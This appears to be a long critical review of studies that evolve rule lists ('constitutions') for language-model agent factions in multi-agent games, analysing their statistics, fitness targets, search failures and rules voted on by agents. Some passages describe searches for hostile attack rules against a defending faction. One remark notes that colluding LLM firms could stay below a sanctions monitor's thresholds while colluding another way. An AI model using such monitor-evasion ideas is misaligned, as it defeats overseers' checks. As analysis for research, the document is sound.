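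Red could also have copied C*. The factions have identical requirements, so two teams with the same rules should tie on average. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) states the general result that a symmetric zero-sum game with a stable solution has a value of zero to each player. Red was 0.355 behind in the last generation, so the search had not found rules as good as Blue's. A short hand-written attack program, by contrast, beats C* easily.

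### Attacks that need an ally

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed only an attack's chance of success. An attack now succeeded 5 percent of the time if the attacker was alone and 60 percent of the time if at least one of its teammates was next to the target.

This weakens lone attackers but makes organised ones more dangerous. Two agents who attack the same target now kill it in a single turn 84 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. If more than about 36 percent of attacks have an ally in place, the average attack is more likely to succeed than before.

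Red's average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66. Kumar and colleagues report that the search found clustering to be valuable, but that Red could not reliably bring agents together on a map where nobody can see who is on which side. As a practical defence, they recommend making harmful actions require coordination.

The individual scores give a different picture. Red's scores in this table are Blue's score plus the published gap.

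| Generation | Blue, ordinary attacks | Red, ordinary attacks | Blue, ally needed | Red, ally needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.404 | 0.707 | −0.262 |
| 5 | 0.642 | 0.375 | 0.628 | −0.309 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.458 | 0.382 | 0.121 |
| 15 | 0.717 | 0.405 | 0.620 | −0.096 |
| 20 | 0.558 | 0.312 | 0.535 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.714 | 0.396 | 0.556 | −0.051 |
| 30 | 0.566 | 0.211 | 0.479 | 0.079 |

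Blue did worse with the supposed defence in all seven generations, and its lead grew only because Red's score collapsed. If the goal was to protect Blue, the defence failed or at best made no difference, since single runs with two games per score are noisy.

Red had already collapsed in generation 1, before the search had time to adapt to the new odds. Two of its scores are also below −0.2, which the published formula does not allow. Most likely, the program did not cap the infighting rate at 1. In that case, Red's rate was at least 1.3 in generation 1 and 1.5 in generation 5. Its agents would have been mostly fighting each other, and group attacks are as deadly to teammates as to opponents.

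The change could explain part of Blue's loss. C* allows an agent to fight back after an attack, and a Blue agent that retaliates alone now succeeds only 5 percent of the time. This retaliation is an exception to Kumar and colleagues' claim that the change matters only to Red because agents following C* do not attack.

### Both sides evolving

The third experiment let both constitutions evolve, Blue's starting from C* and Red's from the zero-sum list. Each faction aimed to maximise the gap in its own favour. Red trailed by an average of 0.005 over 30 generations. Kumar and colleagues describe Blue leading early, Red catching up, and the gap then fluctuating around zero for the final ten generations.

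The lead changed hands during the run, which the average doesn't show. Blue led by an average of 0.18 over the first 12 generations, so Red must have led by an average of about 0.11 over the remaining 18. Kumar and colleagues list scores for three of the last ten generations (22, 26 and 30), and Red was ahead by at least 0.19 in each. The swings were also large. Red was 0.321 ahead in generation 6, even though Blue led on average over the first 12.

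The paper gives two incompatible scores for Red at the end of this run. Its account of the experiment reports a score of 0.191 for Blue and a lead of 0.192 for Red, which implies that Red scored 0.383. Its later comparison of the two games lists Red's score as 0.192, which would make the result nearly a tie. Since 0.192 is also the reported lead, the comparison probably lists the lead in place of Red's score, in which case Red finished with about twice Blue's score.

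Even near-parity would not have shown that the constitutions were good, because two equally bad constitutions would tie on this map, as would two perfect ones. The factions may also never settle on fixed constitutions. Duersch and colleagues prove that a symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many options has a stable solution in fixed strategies only if at least one option never loses to any other. If every constitution loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors, two factions that keep responding to each other can cycle indefinitely.

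### What each side can see

For the fourth experiment, Kumar and colleagues repeated the co-evolution run but varied which action logs each faction could see. In one run, both factions saw the logs of all six agents. In another, Red saw all six logs but Blue saw only those of its own three agents. A third run, in which each faction saw only its own logs, failed because of broken code.

| | Both see everything | Red sees everything, Blue sees only its own side |
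|---|---|---|
| Red's lead, generation 1 | −0.225 | +0.264 |
| Red's lead, generation 10 | −0.034 | −0.038 |
| Red's lead, generation 20 | −0.033 | +0.503 |
| Red's lead, generation 25 | +0.256 | +0.111 |
| Red's lead, generation 30 | +0.267 | +0.415 |

With full information, Blue led by an average of 0.18 through generation 24, and Red led in the last six generations. When Blue could see only its own side, Red led in 25 of the 30 generations. Red has the same information in both runs, so any effect comes from Blue not seeing Red's actions. Blue agents cannot see faction labels, so logs of who attacked whom may be their best clue to who the enemy is.

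The final leads alone are weak evidence because they differ by 0.148, while Red's lead in the second run fell by 0.392 between generations 20 and 25. Blue scored exactly 0.000 in both generations, which could mean that all its agents died without building anything or that its constitution failed to load. The count of 25 generations out of 30 is harder to attribute to a few unlucky games, although the generations are not independent because each constitution descends from the one before.

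The full-information run also hints at how much two runs can differ. It had the same starting constitutions and fitness target as the earlier co-evolution run, and Red finished ahead in both, by 0.267 and 0.192. But Red's lasting lead began in generation 25 in one run, while in the other Red led on average from generation 13 on. Kumar and colleagues do not specify how much of the action logs each side saw in the earlier run, so some of the difference may come from visibility.

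Repeated runs in other studies show that luck can matter far more. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports five runs of a search that used a language model to design a learning agent's observations and rewards. All five succeeded on easy tasks, but on the hard task two reached success rates of 76 and 69 percent while the other three stayed below 10 percent.

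Kumar and colleagues fixed the random seed, but this does not remove variation between runs when a language model runs on an outside provider's servers. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), eight runs with the same search seed and starting samples produced different scores on 23 of 120 tasks. Measuring the effect of Blue's missing information would therefore require several runs per visibility condition.

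### Winning by destroying value

Under the gap target, a result of 0.8 for each faction is no better than zero for each. Duersch and colleagues give a two-player example in which this leads to the worst possible outcome:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You 4, other 4 | You 1, other 2 |
| You choose B | You 2, other 1 | You 0, other 0 |

A player who wants the highest payoff always chooses A, and two such players get 4 each. A player who wants the largest lead always chooses B. If the other player chooses A, switching from A to B lowers the player's own payoff by two points and the other's by three, which turns a tie into a one-point lead. If the other player chooses B, the same switch turns a one-point deficit into a tie. When both players want the largest lead, they therefore get nothing.

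Something similar seems to have happened on the map. The averages below are rounded and cover only the generations for which Kumar and colleagues list scores, five or seven per run.

| Run | Blue | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score as target, Blue fixed at C* (full range) | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 1.09 to 1.31 |
| Gap as target, Blue fixed at C* | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| The same, with an ally needed for attacks | 0.56 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
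| Gap as target, both evolving | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| The same, both see everything | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| The same, only Red sees everything | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the target. The total falls by roughly a sixth between them, and much further when both factions evolve. Some of that further fall may not be due to the gap target, since the unexplained pilot runs also collapsed without it.

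The run in which only Red saw everything is the clearest case of a faction winning while doing worse itself. Between the first and last generations, Red's lead grew from 0.264 to 0.415, but its own score, which reflects its productivity and survival, fell by more than half, from 0.603 to 0.277. Kumar and colleagues call the final lead their strongest Red result on the map.

The effect on a public goods game would be worse. The pool pays every player the same share, so the payout doesn't change the gap between any two players. Each token contributed reduces the giver's lead by one token, whatever the multiplier. Even with six players and a multiplier of 9, where a contributor gets back 1.5 tokens for each one it gives, a player who cared only about its lead would give nothing. Punishment at the price Kumar and colleagues set would always increase the punisher's lead, because spending 0.3 units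 to destroy one improves it by 0.7. They did not report a public goods run with the gap target.

A milder target could create opposition with fewer drawbacks. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes Morgan and Steglitz's "degree of spite", a number that multiplies the opponent's payoff before it is subtracted from the player's own. A degree of 0 leaves the player's own payoff, and 1 gives the full difference between the two. In the example above, A remains the better choice whatever the other player does as long as the degree of spite is below 0.5. At 0.5, a faction on the map would give up a point only if its opponent lost more than two as a result. Kumar and colleagues tried only the two extremes and, for Red, a target that ignored Red's own score.

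In the Core War study, Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI divide a fixed amount of fitness evenly over the length of a battle, and the programs still running at each moment share that moment's portion. Two programs that both survive get 1 each, while one that crashes its rival halfway through and survives gets 1.5. A program therefore gains from crashing its rival only while it keeps running itself. If both crash, neither gets the remaining fitness, so their combined score is lower than if both had survived.

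The search could make Blue's rules robust without giving Blue a hostile target, by maximising Blue's own score against the most damaging Red constitution available. Hargreaves Heap and Seven study a related rule, maximin, in which a player chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff. They show that in some games where both sides can gain, two maximin players do better than two players at a Nash equilibrium. Preparing for a hostile opponent therefore doesn't have to deprive both sides of these gains, though an interest in the gap can.

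### Changing the rules or changing the game

C* changed the agents' instructions, while the ally requirement changed what happened when they attacked. This difference matters when the factions have different owners, because Blue's designer cannot edit Red's constitution, but whoever runs the environment can make attacks harder for everyone.

A market experiment compares the two approaches more directly. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of language models run firms that each produced two goods. The more the firms produced of a good, the lower its price. Firms could avoid competing by dividing the market, with each making mostly one good. The researchers graded this collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) and ran 90 games under each of three conditions:

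| Condition | Average collusion grade | Games with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written constitution forbidding collusion | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made hardly any difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The sanctions reduced collusion in all six model pairings. Fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and rose to 100 percent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based them on the same deterrence condition that applies to fines in the public goods game.

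This is good evidence that a prohibition can fail when agents have a strong reason to ignore it, but it doesn't show that constitutions are generally weak. The ban was a single fixed text that no search had improved, and it competed with an instruction to maximise profit. C*, by contrast, mostly told agents how to do work that their task already required. The comparison also favours the sanctions somewhat, because the program that imposed them monitored the same measures of market concentration and specialisation that determined the collusion grade. Firms could have learned to stay below the thresholds for those measures while colluding in some other way.

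Enforcement also remained necessary. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings over the 90 games, and it acted against at least one firm in all but nine of them.

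## Noise, model habits and broken code in the search

Kumar and colleagues also ran a search on the map with Blue's failure as its only goal, the same goal they had given the hostile Red faction in the public goods game. Red stayed hostile for the whole run in that game, but on the map it gradually returned to building its own projects, a drift they call mode-regression.

### A hostile search that turned productive

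Blue kept C* throughout, and Red's fitness was one minus Blue's score. Red started with five rules: hunt Blue agents, steal to disrupt their work, identify teammates, avoid attacking them, and do nothing productive. With two test games per constitution (K = 2), Red's fitness peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30. The averages for every five generations were:

| Generations | Red's fitness | Blue's score | Red's own score | Rules in Red's list |
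|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.716 | 0.284 | 0.290 | 5.6 |
| 6–10 | 0.734 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 6.0 |
| 11–15 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.311 | 5.8 |
| 16–20 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.370 | 6.0 |
| 21–25 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.386 | 7.0 |
| 26–30 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.419 | 8.6 |

A Red faction that keeps all its members alive, never attacks them and builds nothing scores 0.3, which is close to Red's average in the first 15 generations. An average of 0.419 requires productivity of at least 24 percent, so Red was building again, although its starting rules forbade building and its fitness gave no credit for it.

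Measuring from the peak somewhat exaggerates the fall. The other four generations in the first row averaged 0.68, so generation 5 was a spike. The final score of 0.508 equals the average of the last five generations, so the paper may have reported that average in place of the last score. Based on the averages, fitness fell from about 0.73 to 0.51.

When the search ignored Red's score, Red and Blue had almost the same average score over the whole run, about 0.35. The gap was worse for Red when the search aimed to maximise Red's lead, with Red trailing C* by 0.27 on average. The two runs started from different Red constitutions, which could matter more than the difference in targets.

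### Luck in two games

The search in this study keeps six constitutions. Suppose all six are equally good. Their test scores will still differ by chance, and the search will favour the luckiest. If the score of a single game has a standard deviation of σ, the highest of six averages exceeds the true value by about:

1.27 × σ / √K

The luckiest constitution therefore looks better than it is by 0.90σ at K = 2 and by 0.57σ at K = 5. Halving the K = 2 error would take eight games per constitution.

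A worse constitution can also beat a better one by luck. If the true difference between them is one σ, the worse one scores higher 16 percent of the time at K = 2 and 6 percent at K = 5.

Statisticians call the inflated score of a selected candidate the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in language models that rewrote their own instructions. With 16 test questions, the final score in the search exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Reducing the noise with larger question sets improved accuracy on fresh questions in a classification task but not in grade-school mathematics.

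A few games can be almost useless for ranking strategies. In the capture-the-flag game of *Beyond Static Evaluation*, scores from three games had a rank correlation of 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. The researchers therefore used three games per opponent for a first ranking and 20 for the best candidates. When they removed the 20-game stage, the final strategy's combined score fell from 0.521 to 0.385, the largest drop from removing any single feature, though they ran each variant only once.

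Kumar and colleagues reuse the same random seeds for every candidate constitution. If a seed also determines the map layout, every candidate plays on the same two maps at K = 2. This removes some of the luck, because a difficult map lowers every candidate's score, but the search may then favour rules that suit those two maps.

### What the model tends to write

Luck can explain why a search loses effective hostile rules, but it doesn't favour productive rules over hostile ones. For the search to drift towards productive rules, the model must also propose them more often than hostile ones.

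Language models have habits when they edit repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make 300 consecutive rewrites of short programs for a grid-walking agent and accepted every valid rewrite, so no score influenced the result. In 87 percent of the chains, more than 93 percent of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had appeared before. Random edits by a classical algorithm did not converge in a comparable way. This is evidence of habit in general, but it doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B has a habit of writing productive rules.

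Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, combines noise and habit in one formula. It describes a search that rescores the current version and a proposed rewrite at every step and keeps the one with the higher score. Under certain assumptions about the noise and the edits, the long-run share of each version is proportional to:

its share without selection × e^(β × quality)

Here β measures how strongly the score affects the outcome, and it grows with the square root of the number of test cases. With few test cases, the result stays close to what the model would write without the score.

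Suppose that GPT-OSS-120B, with no selection, would write productive lists 90 percent of the time and hostile lists 10 percent, that the hostile lists have higher fitness, and that β times the fitness difference is 2 at K = 2. The odds in favour of hostile lists then rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and they make up 45 percent of the long-run total. At K = 5, the exponent rises to 3.16 and the hostile share to 72 percent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how extra games could counteract a model's habit without changing it.

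Li's experiments supported the direction of this effect better than its size. Quality rose with the number of test cases in six of seven settings. In the bin-packing tasks, where programs must fit items into as few containers as possible, the search achieved 62 to 88 percent of the predicted gain when the model edited existing programs, but more than predicted when it wrote new ones. The formula also fits the constitution search only loosely, because OpenEvolve stores scores, which lets a constitution with a lucky score remain a parent for many generations without a retest.

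One of Li's results closely resembles mode-regression. Searches that started from an unusually good bin-packing program kept losing quality for 300 steps when the model made small edits. With Claude Haiku 5.5 making the edits, quality fell from 0.9559 to between 0.9503 and 0.9509 within 150 steps, whether each comparison used one, four or 16 test cases. A larger K may therefore slow mode-regression in some searches without stopping it.

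### How well the runs separate the two causes

Kumar and colleagues repeated the hostile search with more games per constitution and then with more generations:

| Run | Peak fitness | Generation of peak | Final fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, 30 generations | 0.871 | 5 | 0.508 |
| K = 5, 30 generations | 0.873 | 18 | 0.825 |
| K = 2, 60 generations | 0.917 | 23 | 0.516 |

They conclude that noise contributes to mode-regression, because K = 5 prevented it, and that the model's habits do too. They recommend at least five games per constitution for this kind of search. This is sensible, and the longer run supports it, since its 60 generations at K = 2 took about 80 percent as many test games as 30 generations at K = 5 but ended far lower.

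The evidence that K caused the difference is weaker. Even if K had no effect, there would be up to a 15 percent chance that both runs at K = 2 would regress and the one at K = 5 would not, depending on how common regression is. Fitness in the K = 5 run also ranged from about 0.60 to 0.87, so its final value depends partly on when the run stopped.

The 60-generation run is also a repeat of the first one, since the published settings differ only in length. Around generation 23, when the longer run reached 0.917, the first run averaged about 0.65. The 0.27 difference is nearly as large as the 0.32 between the final scores at K = 2 and K = 5. The later peak was probably due to chance, because the number of generations still to come should not affect the score at generation 23. Kumar and colleagues write instead that the longer run delayed regression.

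None of the three runs isolates the model's habits. A direct test would start from the hostile rules, accept every valid rewrite and count how many productive rules appear. It needs no games, so repeating it many times would take little compute. Li measured each model's habits this way, with 24 chains of 100 rewrites per setting.

Such a test should also vary the revision prompt. If the hostile search reused the first study's question about wasted turns, the prompt encouraged productive rules. Longer lists may have had another advantage if the grid again sorted constitutions by number of rules.

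The search could have kept its best result, whatever caused the drift. Blue's rules never changed, so a Red constitution that worked in generation 23 would have worked equally well in generation 60. Saving the top few constitutions and retesting them over many games would have kept good rules from being lost to an unlucky comparison and shown which ones had scored well only by chance.

### A 20-line attacker

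Kumar and colleagues wrote a 20-line program to control Red's agents as a reference point. Each agent moves towards the nearest non-allied agent, attacks when next to it and never gathers anything. The program eliminated all three Blue agents by turn 8 of 40, which gave a Blue score of 0.000 and a perfect fitness of 1.

The speed is plausible. At a 25 percent success rate, three kills take twelve attacks on average. Three attackers need about four turns for that, which leaves four turns for walking.

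C* offers little protection against this. It has no rule telling agents to flee, stay together or warn one another. Agents may fight back only under its lowest-priority rule, so on a literal reading, an agent under attack must deposit its wood first. C* kept its lead over the evolving Red in the earlier experiment because the search had not found a competent attack, so that result is evidence of a weak search rather than of a robust C*.

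Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their search does worse than this trivial program. They still value the evolved constitutions because they are readable, though the paper includes none of them.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the search because the program's rules depend on which agents are allies, whereas agents following a constitution cannot see faction labels. Language-model agents may also carry out an attack rule less reliably than code. Putting the program's instructions into a constitution would help separate these problems. If agents with those rules still failed to eliminate Blue, better search could not close the whole gap.

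### How broken code spread

The search stores each constitution as a short piece of Python, so a misplaced quotation mark can make an entire rule list unreadable. When this happened, the simulation recorded a score of zero for both factions. The program saved constitutions as parents without checking that they would load. Once a broken one became the parent, its children failed to load too.

Kumar and colleagues identify two runs that this affected. The hostile search in the public goods game recorded only zeros in generations 2 to 10, then recovered in generation 11 when the program returned to an earlier valid constitution. The map run in which each faction saw only its own agents' actions ended before it could recover.

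Kumar and colleagues say that broken constitutions occasionally won selection at K = 2. But noise cannot inflate the score of such a constitution, which is zero in every game. The fitness targets offer a better explanation. If Red's fitness is one minus Blue's score and both score zero, Red gets a perfect 1. If fitness is the gap between the scores, two zeros give a gap of 0, which is an improvement for whichever faction was behind. Both affected runs used one of these targets. When a faction's fitness is its own score, zero is a poor result, and Kumar and colleagues report no broken constitutions winning selection in runs with that target.

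This explanation assumes that the program calculated fitness from the recorded zeros, which the paper doesn't specify. If the program did, more games would not have helped.

A third run may contain the same error. In the experiment where attacks needed an ally nearby, Red's best result was an exact tie in generation 13. Red never scored above 0.122 in that run, so Blue must also have scored 0.122 or less in that generation, although it scored at least 0.38 in every other generation with a published score. A broken constitution that gave both sides zero would explain both the tie and Blue's low score.

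Kumar and colleagues have since added a syntax check and plan to repeat the affected runs. Such checks are routine elsewhere. The system in *Beyond Static Evaluation* validates each program before it plays, and Gurkan and colleagues returned invalid programs to the model up to five times, with the reason for the failure. Storing the constitutions' rules as plain text would avoid the problem. Any candidate that fails to load should also receive the worst possible fitness directly, whatever the target.

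### When both sides keep changing

Mode-regression occurred against a fixed opponent. When both constitutions evolve, a search can also go wrong because each side prepares only for its latest opponent.

One danger is the rock-paper-scissors cycling described earlier, in which a population "chases its own tail", as Watson and Pollack put it in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). The lead changes in the map runs could come from such a cycle, but they could also be due to chance, because each score is based on two games.

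A related danger is forgetting, in which a side loses its ability to beat an earlier opponent. Suppose Blue evolves a rule to catch Red agents that alternate between contributing nothing and contributing a little. Once Red stops doing this, the rule no longer affects Blue's score, so a later rewrite can delete it without lowering that score. Red can then return to the alternating strategy without being caught by that rule.

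The search can also lose its gradient, meaning the differences in score that show which candidates are better. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) illustrates this with two populations of strings of 100 zeros and ones, where the string with more ones wins. When random changes were equally likely to produce either digit, competition drove both populations to 100 ones. The researchers then biased the changes towards ones in one population and towards zeros in the other. If the favoured population wins every contest, all its members have the same score, and so do all the losers. Selection then can't distinguish better strings from worse ones, and the expected number of ones drifts to the level set by the bias, 75 in one population and 25 in the other.

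The same could happen if Blue evolved against the 20-line attacker. If every version of Blue's rules scored zero, the scores would not distinguish a slightly better defence from a useless one, and the model's habits would determine what came next. Blue would first need a weaker opponent, such as a program that attacks only every third turn. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a more general method, reduced virulence, which at its strongest setting gives the highest fitness to opponents that win exactly half their contests.

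The standard protection against cycling and forgetting is an archive of past opponents. In the Hall of Fame method, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997, the program saves the best member of each population every generation. New candidates play against these champions as well as current opponents. Because the archive keeps growing, later methods remove redundant members to limit the computation.

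Kumar and colleagues could look for cycling and forgetting by playing their existing constitutions against each other. Taking every fifth generation from a 30-generation run gives six Blue and six Red constitutions, or 36 pairings. Five games per pairing would come to 180 games, about as many as in the original run. Forgetting would show up as late Blue constitutions losing to early Red ones that previous Blue constitutions had beaten.

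### Evolving against a growing list of opponents

*Digital Red Queen*, the Core War study by a separate team (Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI), tested its evolving programs, called warriors, far more heavily than the constitution studies tested their rules, which makes it a useful comparison.

Each run starts with one program, called a warrior. In the first round, GPT-4.1 mini rewrites programs to find a warrior that beats it. In the second round, the model searches for one that does well in a battle against both earlier warriors, and so on. Past champions never change. Within each round, a MAP-Elites grid sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the search performed significantly worse.

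| | Two-faction constitutions | *Digital Red Queen* |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents in a test | Latest constitution only | All past champions |
| Search steps before the opponents change | 1 | 1,000 |
| Games per test | 2 in most runs | 20 |
| Independent runs | 1 per condition | 96 |
| Outside opponents for measuring progress | None for evolved constitutions | 317 human-written warriors |

The warriors improved against the human-written programs over successive rounds, and one of the best defeated 80 percent of them. Warriors from different runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. The method itself causes part of the slowdown within each run, because each new champion is a smaller fraction of a growing list.

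The archive accounts for only part of this progress, because performance against human-written warriors improved even in runs where each new warrior faced only the previous champion. The clearest measured benefit of its longer history was a sharp drop in cycling.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* compares its system with OpenEvolve, the tool used in the constitution studies. After 400 iterations with the same model, its system won 62 percent of games against unfamiliar opponents, while OpenEvolve won 31 percent. Its system added past champions to the tests, gave extra weight to difficult opponents and retested the best candidates over more games, so it used more computing power. In a single run without the archive, the combined score fell from 0.521 to 0.450, a smaller drop than when the longer tests were removed.

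An archive of past opponents would be affordable for constitutions, but not cheap. Testing each revision in five games against each of ten past opponents takes 50 games, so thirty generations with two factions would need 3,000. At the first study's cost per game, that would be roughly $800 to $1,700. Testing each candidate in two games first, and playing the full series only with promising ones, would reduce the cost.

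An archive contains only opponents that the search has already found, so it cannot reveal an attack that the search keeps missing. In Core War, the human-written warriors provided opponents from outside the search. The constitution studies could build a similar panel of hand-written opponents, and the 20-line attacker would be an obvious first member.

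## Rules found by search and rules agents vote for

In the searches described so far, a program wrote the constitution and the agents followed it. Niranjani and colleagues compared this with letting agents vote on rules while they played. In the public goods game, the evolved rules scored 0.472 and the voted ones 0.376. The researchers attribute much of the gap to punishment, which the evolved rules included and the voted ones never did, but their tables suggest a different explanation.

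### The comparison

Six GPT-OSS-120B agents played each game under one of three conditions. In the control condition, they had no constitution. In the deliberation condition, they started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments. The agents voted without debate, and an amendment passed if more voted for it than against it. In the evolution condition, they received a fixed constitution from an earlier search. That search was much like the one that produced C*, but it started from a blank list and tested each candidate in only one game.

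The average scores over ten runs were:

| Game | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Map | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

In the map game, the evolved rules clearly did best, while the difference between voted rules and no rules could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The game lasted 80 turns and no agent survived the Overseer's removals, so the highest possible score was 0.5, which one run with evolved rules reached.

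In the trading game, where agents swapped goods to meet private goals, none of the differences was statistically significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps much there, because a good offer depends on what the other trader wants.

### A ceiling at 0.475

Niranjani and colleagues give the maximum score as about 0.6, but in the public goods game it is 0.475. The Overseer removes the poorest agent after rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a removed agent stops earning. The six agents therefore play the following numbers of rounds:

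10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 40 + 40 = 180

Productivity is the agents' average wealth divided by what each would have earned in 40 rounds of full contribution. Six agents playing 40 rounds each would make 240 agent-rounds, so even a group that always contributes everything gets only 180/240 = 0.75. Two of the six agents survive, which adds 0.1:

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.475

The evolved rules averaged more than 99 percent of this maximum, and two of their ten runs reached it, so no other constitution could have done noticeably better at a multiplier of 1.5.

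If nobody contributes and nobody punishes, each agent keeps its tokens, productivity is 0.5 and the formula gives a score of 0.35. The control groups averaged 0.336, slightly less than they would have scored by never using the pool, so something was destroying their wealth.

### What each method wrote

The table compares the evolved rules with the voted rules from the best of the ten deliberation runs, which scored 0.419.

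| Evolved | Deliberated |
|---|---|
| Contribute all ten tokens every round. | Contribute between 1 and 10 percent of your wealth each round. The system corrects anything outside this range. |
| Spend one token punishing a player who gave less than ten in the last round, but never more than one token a round. | Each round, collect 5 percent of communal wealth and share it among the poorest quarter of players, if inequality is high. |
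| Announce each round that you will contribute ten. | Give a one-time grant to any player whose wealth falls below 20 percent of the average. |

Agents can carry out every evolved rule using actions the game provides. Most of the voted rules need an administrator, but no program corrected contributions, collected the tax or paid the grants. Agents read these rules in their prompts and decided for themselves how to respond. A fairer test of self-government would use laws that a program carries out.

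The voted contribution rule also demands very little, since an agent with 100 tokens can obey it by giving one.

The timing of the votes may have put the voters at a further disadvantage. The agents voted every ten rounds, or four times in a 40-round game, so either the first vote came before round 1 or the last came after round 40. If the first vote came after round 10, the agents played ten rounds without rules, while the evolved rules applied from the start. Those ten rounds account for 600 of the 1,800 tokens that agents receive in a game.

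### When contributing destroys money

Niranjani and colleagues then ran all three conditions at multipliers of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75, with ten new runs each. They kept the evolved constitution unchanged, while the voters wrote new rules in every run.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

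When the multiplier was 0.75, the evolved rules went from best to worst. Their score barely changed because productivity is measured against the wealth of a group that contributes everything. The scores of the other two rule sets rose because that benchmark is easy to beat when contributing loses money.

The agents' average final wealth shows more directly what happened:

| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved | Everyone keeps everything |
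|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 284 | 338 | 444 | 300 |
| 1.0 | 261 | 292 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 251 | 263 | 226 | 300 |

Under the evolved rules, agents put almost all their tokens into a pool that destroyed a quarter of them. The constitution required them to contribute ten tokens whatever the multiplier. Every test game used a multiplier of 1.5, so nothing in the search favored an exception for multipliers below 1. A rule to contribute ten tokens if the multiplier is above 1 and none otherwise would have prevented the reversal.

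None of the three conditions came close to the best result at 0.75. A group that contributed nothing and punished nobody would have scored 0.6.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that evolution achieves higher peaks, while deliberation adapts to the incentives. They propose a hybrid in which agents amend an evolved constitution as conditions change. The hybrid could work, but the case for it rests partly on the claim that the voters adapted, and the run-by-run results cast doubt on that claim.

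### How much the agents punished

The paper reports that conflict, the share of the token budget spent on punishment, was zero in every public goods run, but this is inconsistent with the published score for the first control run. Productivity in that run was 0.434, so the score without conflict would be 0.317, but the published score is 0.310. Since conflict has a weight of 0.2, the 0.007 difference implies a conflict rate of about 3.5 percent.

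The same calculation gives rates of up to 4.5 percent for the other control runs, mostly between 1 and 4 percent. Rounding in the published figures can shift a single run's rate by about 0.4 percentage points, too little to explain the pattern. For the trading game, the paper also reports zero conflict throughout, but the calculation gives rates of up to 27 percent.

The runs at a multiplier of 1.0 provide an independent check, because contributions there only move tokens between agents and only punishment can reduce the group's wealth. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, including the punisher's own. If the budget is the 2,400 tokens that six agents would receive over 40 rounds, productivity should equal 0.75 minus four times the conflict rate.

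| Condition at m = 1.0 | Conflict rate inferred from the score | Four times that rate | Actual shortfall from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 2.4% | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Deliberated | 0.5% | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Evolved | about 0% | about 0 | 0.0002 |

The match is close enough to be confident that the zeros in the paper are an error and that agents without a constitution punished regularly. Under the evolved rules, nine of the ten runs at this multiplier had a productivity of exactly 0.750 and the tenth had 0.748, a difference that one punishment token would cause. Agents under these rules therefore seem to have used only one punishment token in ten games, even though the constitution's success was attributed to punishment.

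At the other two multipliers, the same reasoning also gives the amount that agents contributed. The group's total wealth should be:

tokens received + (m − 1) × tokens contributed − 4 × tokens spent on punishment

For example, agents in the original control runs at 1.5 received 1,800 tokens and ended with about 1,724. Punishment removed about 180, including the 45 or so that agents spent on it, so contributions must have added about 104. Each contributed token adds half a token, so agents contributed about 208, or 12 percent of what they received.

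These estimates assume that every punishment token did its full damage. The ranges at 1.5 come from the two separate sets of ten runs.

| Multiplier | Constitution | Share of tokens contributed | Tokens spent on punishment per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 12–14% | 45–55 |
| 1.5 | Deliberated | 34–35% | 20–28 |
| 1.5 | Evolved | about 97% | 0–3 |
| 0.75 | None | about 1% | 72 |
| 0.75 | Deliberated | about 35% | 16 |
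| 0.75 | Evolved | about 98% | about 1 |

The voters contributed about 35 percent of their tokens whether the pool grew by half or shrank by a quarter. Agents without a constitution cut their contributions from about 13 percent to almost nothing when the pool shrank, so in that case voting made agents waste more tokens on the pool. The voters still finished ahead of the control groups because they punished much less, which saved more tokens than their contributions lost.

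Some agents may not have known the multiplier had changed. Niranjani and colleagues write that agents could see the multiplier, but the prompt they print has 1.5 written into the text. The fall in contributions without a constitution suggests that agents either had the right value or learned it from their earnings.

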